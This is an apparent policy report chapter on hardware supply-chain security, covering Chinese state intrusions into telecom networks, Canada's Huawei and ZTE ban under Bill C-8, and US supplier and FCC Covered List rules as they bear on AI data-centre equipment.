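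Gallagher (2026) reported in November, in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, that the US government was warned four years ago of a "perilous" situation created by weaknesses in national telecoms networks.

In August 2026 a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives suggested that Chinese suppliers had played a part in Salt Typhoon's intrusions. American regulators had shut China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom out of the market between 2019 and 2022, but the orders did not require the companies to remove equipment or leave data centres. Constantin reports that the committee counted 143 active China Mobile network assets in US facilities and found that China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

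The committee said the routing evidence was not definitive, and did not allege that China Mobile's American staff knew of the campaign. That caution is right, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know what it contains. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who make a similar objection more forcefully. The finding about leftover equipment is firmer, and a data centre that rents space to other companies can check for such equipment.

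### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a separate Chinese group that has broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks. US officials believe it is preparing to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The locations of its targets are consistent with that. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen found the targets concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases. The group also stole documents about military operations, so Lumen's lead researcher, Mike Horka, thinks it combines espionage with preparation for sabotage.

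Volt Typhoon reaches each target through a chain of hijacked devices, such as home routers, and then discards the chain. It can build a new one in less than two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, but Horka warned that the count is incomplete (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*).

Kapko lists 11 brands whose products the group has compromised. Eight are American, including Cisco, Fortinet and Netgear. The others are Check Point from Israel, ManageEngine from an Indian company, and TP-Link, which began in China. Unlike the intrusions in the Salt Typhoon advisory, some of these used zero-days. The four products that Lumen confirmed as zero-day targets all come from American companies. Several of them are central management tools, which give an intruder control of many devices at once, as a data centre's BMC management software would.

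China's virus-response agency called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Chinese diplomats had made remarks at a private meeting that December which US officials took as an indirect admission. Lumen's technical evidence is more useful than either statement, but Lumen is not a neutral observer, because it was a victim of Chinese hackers.

Such groups still often route their attacks through home and office devices. In August 2026 US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used compromised internet-connected devices against the Department of Energy and power companies, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

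### What British engineers found in Huawei's code

Britain's experience with Huawei is valuable because none of these cases involves a close look at a Chinese manufacturer's products. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment for British telecoms networks. From 2014 a board led by British government officials oversaw the centre and published annual reports.

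The board severely criticised Huawei's engineering in its 2019 report. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in the previous year. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the rest. The centre also could not generally confirm that the software Huawei shipped came from the source code it had inspected. The board concluded that it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk. Huawei accepted that it had to improve and had already promised to spend $2 billion on its software engineering.

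The report stated that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This judgement, which is often overstated when quoted, covers only the defects that the centre found and does not rule out a hidden function that it missed. Any capable attacker could still use the known defects, with or without Huawei's cooperation.

The board's 2020 report described a flaw of national significance in Huawei's broadband equipment. The flaw required British operators to take extraordinary measures, though officials did not believe anyone had exploited it. No other large supplier's code went through a comparable public process, so the reports show that Huawei's engineering was poor but not whether it was worse than its competitors'.

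### Cases involving AI equipment

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone tampering with hardware or firmware inside an AI data centre. Attackers exploited the AMI flaw in BMCs during that period, but the US government has not named the victims.

The closest recorded case is also American. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips and servers to catch smuggling to China, and that some trackers were inside the servers. A tracker does not have to alter the firmware, but anyone who can put one inside a server has the physical access that NSA staff used in 2010.

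In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA said its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence.

In Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*, Brian Dunphy of Eclypsium says that businesses usually cannot tell whether firmware still matches the maker's original. The interview describes no incident at an AI site, even though Eclypsium sells monitoring for GPUs and would benefit from citing one. If Dunphy is right, though, a successful attack on firmware could go unnoticed, and a victim that did notice might not disclose it.

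### Does country of origin predict compromise?

Most of the brands that intruders exploited were Western, which suggests that a vendor's country of origin is a poor predictor of risk. Buyers can also infer little from origin about who the intruder will be. An NSA catalogue of spying tools, reproduced in *HEADWATER* (Schneier, 2014), offered a hidden implant that NSA staff could install on Huawei routers over the internet. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, had a reputation for neutrality, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and weakened products that it sold to governments around the world.

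| Case | Home of the brand | Who was responsible | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interception | United States, in the photograph | United States | Opened shipments |
| HEADWATER | China | United States | Remote installation |
| Crypto AG | Switzerland | United States and West Germany | Owned the maker |
| Juniper | United States | A state, unconfirmed but possibly China | Broke into the maker |
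| Pagers | Taiwan | Israel | Posed as a supplier |
| Salt Typhoon | United States, for the listed flaws | China | Known flaws |
| Volt Typhoon | Mostly United States | China | Known flaws and zero-days |

None of these is a confirmed case of a government ordering a company in its own country to plant a hidden function, which is the main fear about Chinese suppliers. The closest allegation is a 2021 Bloomberg report that Chinese spies used a Huawei software update to insert malicious code into an Australian telecoms network in 2012. Nearly two dozen former officials told Bloomberg they had received briefings about it. Huawei rejected the story, and no government has published the code.

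Counting exploited brands is a seriously flawed method because it ignores how many devices of each brand are in use. American networks contain mostly American equipment, partly because the government kept Huawei out of the large ones. Suppose an operator has 900 American devices and 100 Chinese ones, and intruders get into 18 of the American devices and four of the Chinese ones. American devices account for 82 per cent of the break-ins, but the break-in rate is 4 per cent for Chinese devices and 2 per cent for American ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate these rates for real networks, so the recorded cases cannot show whether Chinese equipment is safer or more dangerous per device.

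Supporters of restrictions reply that past incidents are the wrong way to judge the risk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and a company that can sign firmware for thousands of customers could do great harm with one release. Huawei says it has never received such an order and would refuse one. Since 2021 China has also required makers to report newly discovered flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could give the state's hackers early knowledge of weaknesses that nobody planted. A government planning for a war would also have good reason to leave a hidden function unused until it began, and Juniper took about three years to find an alteration in its own code.

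This reply is persuasive about who could cause harm, but it barely addresses how likely they are to do it. It also applies to other countries. American law can compel companies to help with surveillance too, so a Chinese buyer of NVIDIA chips has a similar worry. A buyer can use a supplier's origin to identify which government could pressure the supplier, and this matters most for parts whose maker can change the firmware after delivery. Origin is much less useful for predicting ordinary break-ins. In February 2025, for example, intruders, probably from Salt Typhoon, compromised three devices at a Canadian telecoms company, according to Canada's cyber security agency. They used a flaw in Cisco's software that had been public since October 2023.

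## Canada's ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment

In May 2022 Canada announced that it would exclude Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, from its 4G and 5G mobile networks. The government's main worry was that the Chinese government could give the companies orders. It did not accuse either company of hiding anything in its products. Ministers took four years to obtain the legal power to enforce the ban, and by December 2026 they had apparently not used it.

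### Testing before the ban

Canada previously relied on laboratory tests and partial exclusion. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ran a Security Review Program with the telecoms companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Policy Statement* of 19 May 2022, Canada had kept Huawei and ZTE out of the sensitive areas of 3G and 4G networks. Carriers could use the two companies' equipment in less sensitive areas once an independent laboratory had tested it. The government also restricted managed services, in which a supplier's own staff run part of a carrier's network.

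This compromise works only if engineers can separate the sensitive areas from the rest, which they mostly can in a 4G network. The core identifies subscribers and directs their traffic, while the radio equipment on a tower serves nearby phones. In a 5G network, more of the sensitive functions run as software, and carriers can move them out of the core and closer to users to reduce delay. According to Public Safety Canada's briefing binder *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), the government's 5G review found that risks would be harder to contain because the sensitive functions are more interconnected.

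The review began in 2018 and took nearly four years. For most of that time, China held two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, whom it had detained shortly after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the United States' request. Many observers thought the detentions slowed the decision. Carriers had to keep buying equipment in the meantime. According to *Telcos removing Huawei equipment left in the lurch* (Reevely, 2025), Iristel, which serves remote areas, chose Huawei as late as 2019, after a federal security review approved the equipment.

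### Reasons and deadlines

The Canadian government banned Huawei and ZTE equipment mainly because the companies "could be compelled to comply with extrajudicial directions from foreign governments", meaning orders that no court had approved. Testing the equipment cannot rule out this risk, because the order might come after the test.

As its second reason, the government said that growing restrictions on access to components were pushing suppliers from well-known parts to others. It did not name the restrictions, but the United States had been cutting Huawei off from American chip technology since 2019. If a maker replaces a chip, the laboratory's earlier results no longer fully apply, and the testers may know little about the new part. The government expected this to make thorough testing harder for "a number of potential suppliers", so its argument extended beyond Huawei and ZTE.

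It also pointed out that Canada's closest allies shared its concerns and had taken steps that would let them ban the two companies. Their position adds little evidence about the equipment, since their concerns were much the same, but it gave Canada, which shares intelligence with them, a practical reason for a ban.

The statement set these deadlines, which also applied to managed services for 4G and 5G:

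| Huawei and ZTE equipment | New equipment | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 5G | Not allowed | Out by 28 June 2024 |
| 4G | Not allowed | Out by 31 December 2027 |
| GPON, which brings fibre connections to homes | Restrictions to follow | No date |

The government expected carriers to stop buying 4G and 5G equipment from the two companies by 1 September 2022. Equipment awaiting removal would have to meet any testing requirements the government set.

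Later documents describe the deadlines differently. In September 2025, the *Question Period Note* (2025) from ISED, the federal industry department, put "originally" before the two dates that had already passed but kept the 2027 date for 4G. Two months later, Public Safety Canada's binder described timelines that allowed carriers to replace both 4G and 5G equipment by 2027. Officials probably expected a future order to set a new date for 5G. Neither document announced one, so the 2022 statement remains the best source for what the government decided.

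Carriers got more than five and a half years to remove 4G equipment. Public Safety Canada attributes this timing to carriers' normal upgrade cycles, so the deadline reflects the cost of replacement more than the level of danger.

### Four years without a law

When François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, announced the ban, he had no authority to enforce it. The government promised a law to follow.

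| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Government introduces Bill C-26 |
| 28 June 2024 | 5G removal date passes with no law in force |
| December 2024 | Senate passes C-26 with small amendments |
| January 2025 | Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogues Parliament and C-26 dies |
| 18 June 2025 | Government introduces Bill C-8 |
| 15 June 2026 | C-8 becomes law |

Prorogation ends a session of Parliament and kills its unfinished bills, including C-26, which needed only the House of Commons' approval of the Senate's amendments. Reevely writes that nobody had made the bill a priority during its two and a half years in Parliament, though nobody had actively held it up. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) found no substantive changes between the version of C-26 that the House had passed and the new Bill C-8, so Parliament spent another year on largely the same text.

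In the meantime, compliance was voluntary. Mélanie Joly, the current industry minister, said that the 2022 statement did not give the government "any form of teeth" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence*, 27 January 2026). A carrier that complied early paid for new equipment while a slower competitor kept its old equipment. After C-26 died, Iristel said it would slow down and replace Huawei products only when they broke or became obsolete.

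### The power to exclude a supplier

Bill C-8, formally the Government of Canada's *An Act respecting cyber security* (2026), adds security to the objectives of the Telecommunications Act and creates two main kinds of order. The cabinet can forbid a telecommunications service provider to use any product or service from a named supplier, and can order the provider to remove what it already has. Either order can cover all or part of a network, so the cabinet could treat 4G and 5G differently, as it did in 2022.

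The industry minister has more detailed powers and can ban a specified product, attach conditions to its use, require a security plan or send a carrier's purchasing plans for review. The minister can also forbid a carrier from upgrading a product. That could block a suspect firmware release without removing the equipment, but the carrier would miss any genuine security fixes in the same release.

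Before making an order, the cabinet or minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the order is necessary to secure the Canadian telecommunications system. The order must also be reasonable given the gravity of the threat. They must consider what it would cost carriers and how it would affect carriers' operations, telecoms services and privacy. A carrier can challenge an order in the Federal Court.

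Joly told the committee that the bill requires consultation with affected parties before any order. The final Act requires this for the cabinet's bans and for the minister's orders to cut off someone's service, but not for the minister's orders about products. General administrative law may still require the minister to consult on those.

The government normally has to publish an order within 90 days, but it can keep its contents, or even its existence, secret. If it does, it must tell two national security review bodies within 90 days. An annual report to Parliament gives the number and nature of all orders.

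### Judges, secrecy and encryption

Frank Caputo, a Conservative member of the committee, argued that a judge should approve orders in advance, because Parliament reviews them only after the government has acted. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), the committee adopted three Conservative amendments, one requiring a judge's approval for security orders and two giving judges control over secrecy.

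Officials replied that this would be too slow. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *Evidence* (2026) for 5 February, Andre Arbour of the industry department estimated that urgent action which might otherwise take days would probably take months. He also said the government could not show a court its confidential cabinet discussions. Caputo answered that the law could make an exception for emergencies and let a judge review the decision afterwards.

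The argument about speed is persuasive for an attack in progress but much weaker for removing equipment over several years, since a few months in court would hardly matter. Dane Lloyd, another Conservative, made a similar point when he told Arbour that the bill was about possible weaknesses in equipment, not live attacks. Arbour replied that it was about both. A law could reasonably have used different procedures for the two.

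Parliament never settled the question on its merits, because on 25 March 2026 the Speaker struck out the three amendments for going beyond the bill's original scope. Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois had foreseen this and urged the committee to adopt the government's weaker alternative as well. The committee did, so the final Act lists factors that the government must consider before making an order secret, including the effect on transparency.

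Civil liberties groups feared that the minister could order carriers to weaken encryption. One proposed amendment would have protected the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of networks. Arbour warned that the word "availability" could block the removal of risky equipment, because replacing equipment sometimes requires taking a network offline. The committee instead barred the minister from ordering anyone to decode an encrypted private communication. This wording is clearer but narrower, since it does not expressly forbid an order to use a weaker encryption standard.

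### What removal cost the carriers

There appears to be no published industry-wide total for the cost of removing the equipment. Iristel's chief executive, Samer Bishay, once put his company's cost in the tens of millions of dollars. Telus, one of the country's largest carriers, warned investors in its 2023 annual report that the cost of full removal "could be material". In June 2026, a spokesperson for the Canadian Telecommunications Association had no figures for how much of the equipment remained.

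Bell and Telus reduced the cost by replacing Huawei equipment when they were due to upgrade it anyway. Telus replaced 4G-only hardware with equipment that supports both 4G and 5G. The cost of a ban is therefore less than the price of the new equipment. If a carrier installed a C$50,000 radio in 2019 and expected it to last ten years, removing it at the end of 2027 would waste at most about two years of use, worth C$10,000, plus the labour. A 5G radio with the same price and expected life, installed in mid-2021 and removed by the 2024 deadline, would lose seven years of use, worth C$35,000.

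The ban is harder on small carriers because they have fewer customers to share the cost and some of their towers are in the Arctic. Eric Smith, a senior vice-president of the telecommunications association, told senators that some small providers might have to close, according to The Wire Report's *Cybersecurity regulations not yet ‘ready to go’ under Bill C-8* (2026). He proposed letting the cabinet consider compensation case by case, perhaps using proceeds from radio spectrum auctions. He also wanted legal protection for companies that break a contract to obey an order. Smith represents the companies that would receive the money, but Iristel's case supports compensation on grounds of fairness, because the company had bought equipment that the government had approved.

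Joly rejected compensation. In an exchange published by openparliament.ca, she said most of the investment would come from the telecoms companies and was in their own interest. Under the Act, nobody is entitled to compensation for losses from an order, but the government could still choose to pay it, according to Public Safety Canada's binder. The United States partly compensated carriers for a similar removal programme.

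### No public order by December 2026

In January 2026 Lloyd asked Joly whether she would use the new powers to remove any remaining Huawei technology. "Of course. That's the goal," she replied. She also said that ministers had not discussed reconsidering the ban during the prime minister's recent trip to China.

Nine days after the bill became law, however, 华侨网's *加拿大刚通过网络安全新法，矛头直指中国！但暂不出手封杀* (2026) reported that an unnamed government source had said there was no plan to use the powers against companies from China or any other country. 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, states that it has not verified the article. One anonymous source is weak evidence of a settled policy, but the lack of any public order since then is consistent with the source's claim.

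The time needed to write regulations does not explain the delay. The changes to the Telecommunications Act took effect immediately, according to a Government of Canada news release (2026). Officials told senators in May that regulations under the bill would take 12 to 18 months, but those mainly concern its second part, on critical infrastructure.

Diplomacy may be part of the explanation. In January China agreed to lower barriers to Canadian farm products, and Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff. An order naming Huawei would put this improvement in relations at risk. Such an order may also seem unnecessary. Iain Grant, a telecoms analyst quoted in the 华侨网 article, said carriers already know which suppliers the government distrusts and have little reason to buy equipment they might later have to remove at their own expense.

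Grant's argument works better for new purchases than for old equipment. In *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*, Legree (2026) reported on 3 December that Bell and Telus would not commit to the government's original deadline. This presumably means the 4G deadline at the end of 2027, since the 5G deadline had long passed. In January 2025 Bell had said it was replacing its 4G equipment in line with the government's timeline. Without an order, neither company faces a penalty for being late.

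### Comparing 5G networks with AI facilities

The concern about compulsion applies equally to suppliers of BMC and switch firmware, because they can change equipment after delivery. The restriction on managed services is also relevant, because a company that maintains cooling equipment remotely may be able to turn it off without a hidden function.

Canada's doubts about testing may apply even more strongly to AI equipment, which gets new firmware so often that a laboratory could easily still be testing one version when the next arrives.

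AI operators can contain a suspect part more easily than 5G carriers can, though, because they control nearly everything in the building, whereas a 5G network has to serve the public across the country. An AI operator can isolate the management network and encrypt traffic before it enters an optical transceiver. A transceiver that cannot read the traffic is in a similar position to the radio equipment that Canada used to allow after testing. For such parts, Canada's older approach may be a better model than its ban, although encryption would not stop a kill switch.

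The difficulty of removal depends heavily on the part. Crews replacing mobile equipment have to visit towers, some of them remote, but the 350,000 transceivers in the earlier example are all in one building. If each technician could replace and test 20 an hour, a team of 50 would finish in 350 hours, or about 44 eight-hour shifts. They could work on one section at a time while the rest of the cluster kept running. Replacing a BMC is harder because it may mean replacing the whole server board, and replacing a cooling controller may require a shutdown.

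A removal period as long as Canada's would make little sense for AI servers. Many operators would replace them within five and a half years anyway, so a ban on new purchases would achieve most of the same result. A long removal period would suit building controllers better, since some of them far outlast the servers. It is also a poor defence against model theft, because removing the equipment later does not recover a stolen model.

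Banning named suppliers is much less effective in a data centre than in a telecom network. Huawei and ZTE sell complete network products under their own names, and they have few competitors. An AI server is sold under one company's brand but contains parts from many others. The cabinet can ban products "provided by" a named company, but it is unclear whether such a ban would cover that company's chip inside another maker's switch. The minister's power over specified products might be more useful in that case, if officials knew which products contained the chip.

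The failure of one AI data centre would also usually affect far fewer people than the failure of a large telecom carrier, so national intervention is harder to justify on the same grounds. A failure at Rogers, another large Canadian carrier, cut off 12 million customers in 2022.

### Whether the new powers reach data centres

Only a telecommunications service provider can receive an order to remove equipment. The Government of Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993) defines such a provider as a person who provides basic telecommunications services. A company that only rents out AI servers would not normally meet this definition. Arbour told the committee that data centres connected to carriers' networks "are not themselves telecommunications service providers".

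The minister could still pressure such a company by ordering carriers to stop serving it or to impose conditions on its connection. Cutting off a data centre would be a drastic response to a suspect controller, and the minister would have to show a threat to the telecommunications system.

Telus is clearly a service provider, but it is less clear whether its AI data centres count as part of its telecoms facilities. The broad definition includes any apparatus "capable of being used for telecommunications", and telecommunications includes sending signals by wire or fibre. A data-centre switch seems to qualify, and a server with a network card might too. The Act also covers products used "in relation to" these facilities, which could include the equipment that powers or cools them.

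The purpose of the powers limits them more tightly. According to a speech on the bill in the Senate of Canada, the government can use them only to make providers secure their networks, not for other security goals. If Telus managed its AI servers and its mobile network through the same system, a compromised BMC could threaten phone service, and an order would be easy to justify. If the data centre were isolated and the only danger was the theft of a customer's model, the government would have a weak case for one. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

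The *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), the second part of Bill C-8, will require designated operators to manage risks from their suppliers and report material changes in their supply chains. It was not in force in June 2026. The Act lists six kinds of vital services and systems, including telecommunications, banking and nuclear energy, but not data centres. The cabinet can add others only if they fall under federal authority, which could be an obstacle for a provincially regulated data centre.

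| Facility | Order to remove equipment | Duties under the second part, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI data centre | No, unless the company also provides basic telecoms services | None unless the cabinet adds it |
| Carrier's AI data centre, isolated from its network | Possible on the wording, hard to justify | Probably none |
| Carrier's data centre that helps run its network | Probably yes | Probably yes |
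| Independent data centre that a bank relies on | No | Indirect, through the bank |

The last row may matter most in practice. Public Safety Canada gives cloud storage and rented computing as examples of outside services whose risks an operator must manage. A designated bank might therefore ask an AI data centre who made its controllers, even though no law requires the data centre to find out.

### The criteria for sovereign AI data centres

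Ottawa can also influence these facilities by choosing which projects to support. Between 15 January and 15 February 2026, it invited proposals for Canadian AI data centres of more than 100 megawatts. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists seven criteria, including energy, readiness, cost and "sovereignty factors". It does not define "sovereignty factors" or mention firmware, high-risk suppliers or the origin of components. The full form, which applicants had to request by email, may have required more information.

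The published criteria favour projects that make the most of Canadian partners and supply chains. This preference is mainly economic and is a weak security test, because Canadian firms could own the building and assemble the racks while the BMC firmware and transceivers came from suppliers nobody had checked.

In May the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was advancing a proposed Telus data centre in British Columbia under this initiative. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, spoke of keeping Canadian data, intellectual property and economic advantage on Canadian soil. Even if the data centre is in Canada and benefits Canadians, a foreign supplier may still be able to update the equipment inside. The government had not yet committed any funding, and the memoranda of understanding it planned to sign with developers are non-binding. It could still make component checks a condition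 of any later funding, before Telus or any other developer orders the equipment.

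## Supplier and country-of-origin rules elsewhere

Canada's new law lets ministers ban a supplier by name. The United States has had a ban of that kind since 2018 and has since added two broader ones. One bars any product that contains a listed company's parts, and the other bars a whole category of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules mostly with phone networks, cameras and drones in mind, so the rules cover AI data-centre equipment unevenly. For example, as of early December 2026, a new home router assembled in an allied country faces a stricter American rule than a new data-centre switch from an unlisted Chinese company.

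### How the three kinds of ban work

| | Ban on a named firm | Ban on a named firm's components | Ban on a category made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The firm's name on a list | A listed firm's part inside any product | The place of production |
| What it stops | The firm's new products | New products that contain the part | New foreign models of that type |
| What it usually leaves in use | Installed equipment, and the firm's chips in other brands | Installed equipment, and the firm's software | Installed equipment, and every other type of product |
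| How sellers get round it | New brand names and subsidiaries | Hiding the chip's maker, or never asking | Designing a product to fall just outside the definition |

Companies can easily change their names, which can weaken bans that list them by name. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has investigated alleged sales of listed companies' products under other brands, and in July 2026 it asked for comments on "white labelling", in which one company sells another's product as its own. A component ban makes rebranding less useful, but sellers must know who made each chip to comply. A category ban applies regardless of who made the product, so rebranding does not help evade it, but the ban also shuts out manufacturers that no government suspects.

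### Section 889 and federal contractors

Section 889 of the US defence authorisation law for 2019 names five Chinese companies: Huawei and ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the radio maker Hytera. Since August 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying systems that use the companies' covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component". Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses such equipment itself, even in work unrelated to the government.

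The 2020 provision covers equipment that is already installed, which most other American rules do not. If an AI company with a federal contract finds a Huawei switch in its own network, it generally has to remove the switch or give up the contract. A company that does no federal business can keep such a switch.

Section 889 has gaps that matter in a data centre. It exempts equipment that cannot route user data or make it visible, so a Huawei power inverter beside the server hall would probably be acceptable, although it could cut the power. Contractors also only have to make a "reasonable inquiry", which the purchasing regulations define as a search of information the company already has, with no audit required, so a company that has never asked who made its management switches can truthfully report that it knows of no problem.

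### The Covered List

In March 2020 the Secure Networks Act extended the restrictions from government purchasing to communications networks. It required the FCC to publish the Covered List, barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment on the list, and created a fund to help smaller carriers remove listed equipment they already had.

Removal cost far more than expected. In 2020 the FCC estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, based on carriers' own figures, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then asked for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC approved $4.98 billion. For several years the fund could pay only about 40 cents of each approved dollar, and some carriers delayed the work. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion.

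A national security agency, an interagency body or Congress decides that some equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC then has to add it to the list. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) says that the FCC usually does so on the next business day and does not reconsider the finding. Overturning a listing is harder. FCC staff make the additions, and the agency has argued in court that a company must ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision before it can sue.

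At first, being on the list mainly affected subsidies. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required the FCC to stop authorising listed equipment, and the FCC adopted rules for this in November 2022. Since nearly all electronics need an authorisation, the list became a ban on selling new models to anyone in the country.

The ban is harder to enforce for data-centre equipment than for phones. A product with a radio, such as a phone, normally needs certification, which involves an application and an independent reviewer. Servers and switches without radios can normally use a supplier's declaration, for which the company responsible for the product has it tested and keeps the paperwork, but submits no application to the FCC. Listed companies cannot use this route, but another manufacturer could use it for a product containing a listed firm's chip that it had overlooked. The FCC has proposed a register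 of self-declared products, which would at least give investigators a list of products to check.

### The Hikvision ruling

The list covers all telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covers such equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only for certain uses, including public safety and guarding critical infrastructure. Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 rules in the federal appeals court in Washington.

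In April 2024 the court let the companies' listing stand, because Congress had in effect endorsed the list's contents when it passed the 2021 Act. But it struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as "unjustifiably broad". The definition covered anything connected with sectors such as food, finance and commercial buildings, so it could apply to a camera in almost any workplace. The FCC adopted a new definition in July 2026.

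The case shows why a ban that depends on use is hard to administer. A customer can install the same camera in a bakery or at the door of a server hall, and the manufacturer may never learn which. The FCC therefore authorises none of these companies' covered equipment until the full Commission has approved a plan for keeping it away from the forbidden uses, so until then the limited ban is in effect a complete one.

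### What the July 2026 order prohibits

The FCC's first component restriction, in October 2025, covered modular transmitters, which are self-contained radio units that manufacturers build into their products. Its July 2026 order, FCC 26-50, extended the restriction to logic-bearing parts in general. The FCC refuses a device containing such a part from a listed company only if it would refuse that company's own version of the device.

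The FCC would not authorise a switch that a Taiwanese manufacturer built around a chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, because Huawei could not get its own switch authorised. If the manufacturer instead built a security camera with a Dahua part, authorisation would depend on whether the FCC had approved Dahua's compliance plan. China Mobile is on the FCC's list for its telecoms services, and the FCC says that listing a service has no effect on equipment.

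The order does not cover parts from unlisted Chinese companies. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had asked the FCC to ban logic-bearing parts from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. They said the risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers". The FCC found little evidence in the comments to support such a broad ban and accepted that it would be very difficult to apply, but left the question open.

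The order would reach much further if a national security agency made the finding needed to add communications equipment from the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT to the Covered List. The component rule would then automatically apply to other companies' devices containing chips from any of the three. Chris McGuire, whose comments the FCC cites repeatedly, wanted all three on the list, but the FCC replied that it cannot add them on its own initiative. Congress has already told federal agencies to stop buying electronics that contain the three companies' chips, starting in December 2027.

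Devices that already have an authorisation are unaffected. FDD told the FCC in August that thousands of authorised devices still tie listed companies to the American market. The FCC also exempted applications that were pending when the rule took effect on 13 October, but it decided against a long transition because manufacturers could have used the time to "flood the market".

In a separate measure in June 2026, the FCC prohibited further imports and marketing of previously authorised equipment added to its Covered List in 2024 or earlier, according to Goel and colleagues. Owners can keep using equipment they already have. The Covered List therefore now limits sales of older models from companies such as Huawei, although it is usually described as blocking only new authorisations.

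### Drones, routers, inverters and robots

Until December 2025, every entry on the list was based on who made the equipment or provided the service. That month the FCC added foreign-produced drones and their critical components. It added foreign-produced routers in March 2026, then the power inverters discussed earlier and advanced ground robots in July.

These entries name no country. Morrison Foerster describes them as neutral on their face but "widely understood to target technology produced in China". In practice they also block new models from Taiwan, Mexico or Germany, and from American brands that manufacture abroad.

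The router entry does not cover data-centre switches. The FCC took its definition from NIST, which describes routers as consumer-grade devices, intended mainly for homes, that customers can install themselves. Pillsbury, a law firm, calls them "commercial routers" in its summary, which could needlessly alarm data-centre buyers. A manufacturer could also avoid the entry by selling much the same hardware as a product for small offices.

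The robot entry can have a minor effect on data centres. It covers networked machines heavier than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that sense their surroundings and move about under software control, so it would probably include a foreign four-legged robot that patrols a server hall. It would not include a robotic arm bolted to the floor, because the arm cannot move about.

Manufacturers can ask the Pentagon or, for most categories, the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts a product or group of products. The first router approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, came 22 days after the listing, and Amazon's eero followed eight days later. The FCC has also exempted toy drones. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

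A category listing can also disrupt products that remain legal. Swapping one chip for another can count as a modification, and the rules forbid modifications to listed equipment. In May and June 2026 the FCC granted one-year waivers so that companies could change parts in authorised home routers when the original parts ran short. Separate waivers, described earlier, cover security updates.

The category listings do not trigger the component rule. As Steptoe points out, a company that makes routers abroad does not become a listed company, so other manufacturers can still use its chips. The table applies the rules to some equipment that an operator might consider.

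| Equipment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Huawei switch | Cannot get authorisation |
| New switch from another maker, with a HiSilicon chip | Cannot get authorisation |
| New switch from an unlisted Chinese maker, with no listed parts | Can get authorisation |
| New home router assembled abroad | Needs a conditional approval first |
| Huawei switch already installed | Can stay, but may cost the owner its federal contracts |

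Operators with the most to protect should therefore not treat an FCC authorisation as evidence that anyone has vetted the switch's manufacturer. It shows only that the product meets interference rules and, if the paperwork is accurate, that it contains no prohibited parts.

### American policy on AI facilities

The most direct American statement on foreign parts in AI facilities is in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the plan calls for security measures to stop adversaries from "inserting sensitive inputs" into data centres and the energy systems that supply them. It also calls for American AI computing to run on American products and, according to Steptoe, for supporting infrastructure to be free of foreign adversaries' hardware and software.

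Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in July 2025 that the first Trump administration had struggled to persuade companies to tear out banned equipment, and that the new plan aimed to avoid repeating this. The removal fund's overruns support his argument. Rejecting a pump controller at the design stage is much cheaper than replacing it in a running building.

But the plan is not binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, and "American products" is a loose standard. NVIDIA, for example, is American but relies heavily on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, and its servers contain parts from many countries.

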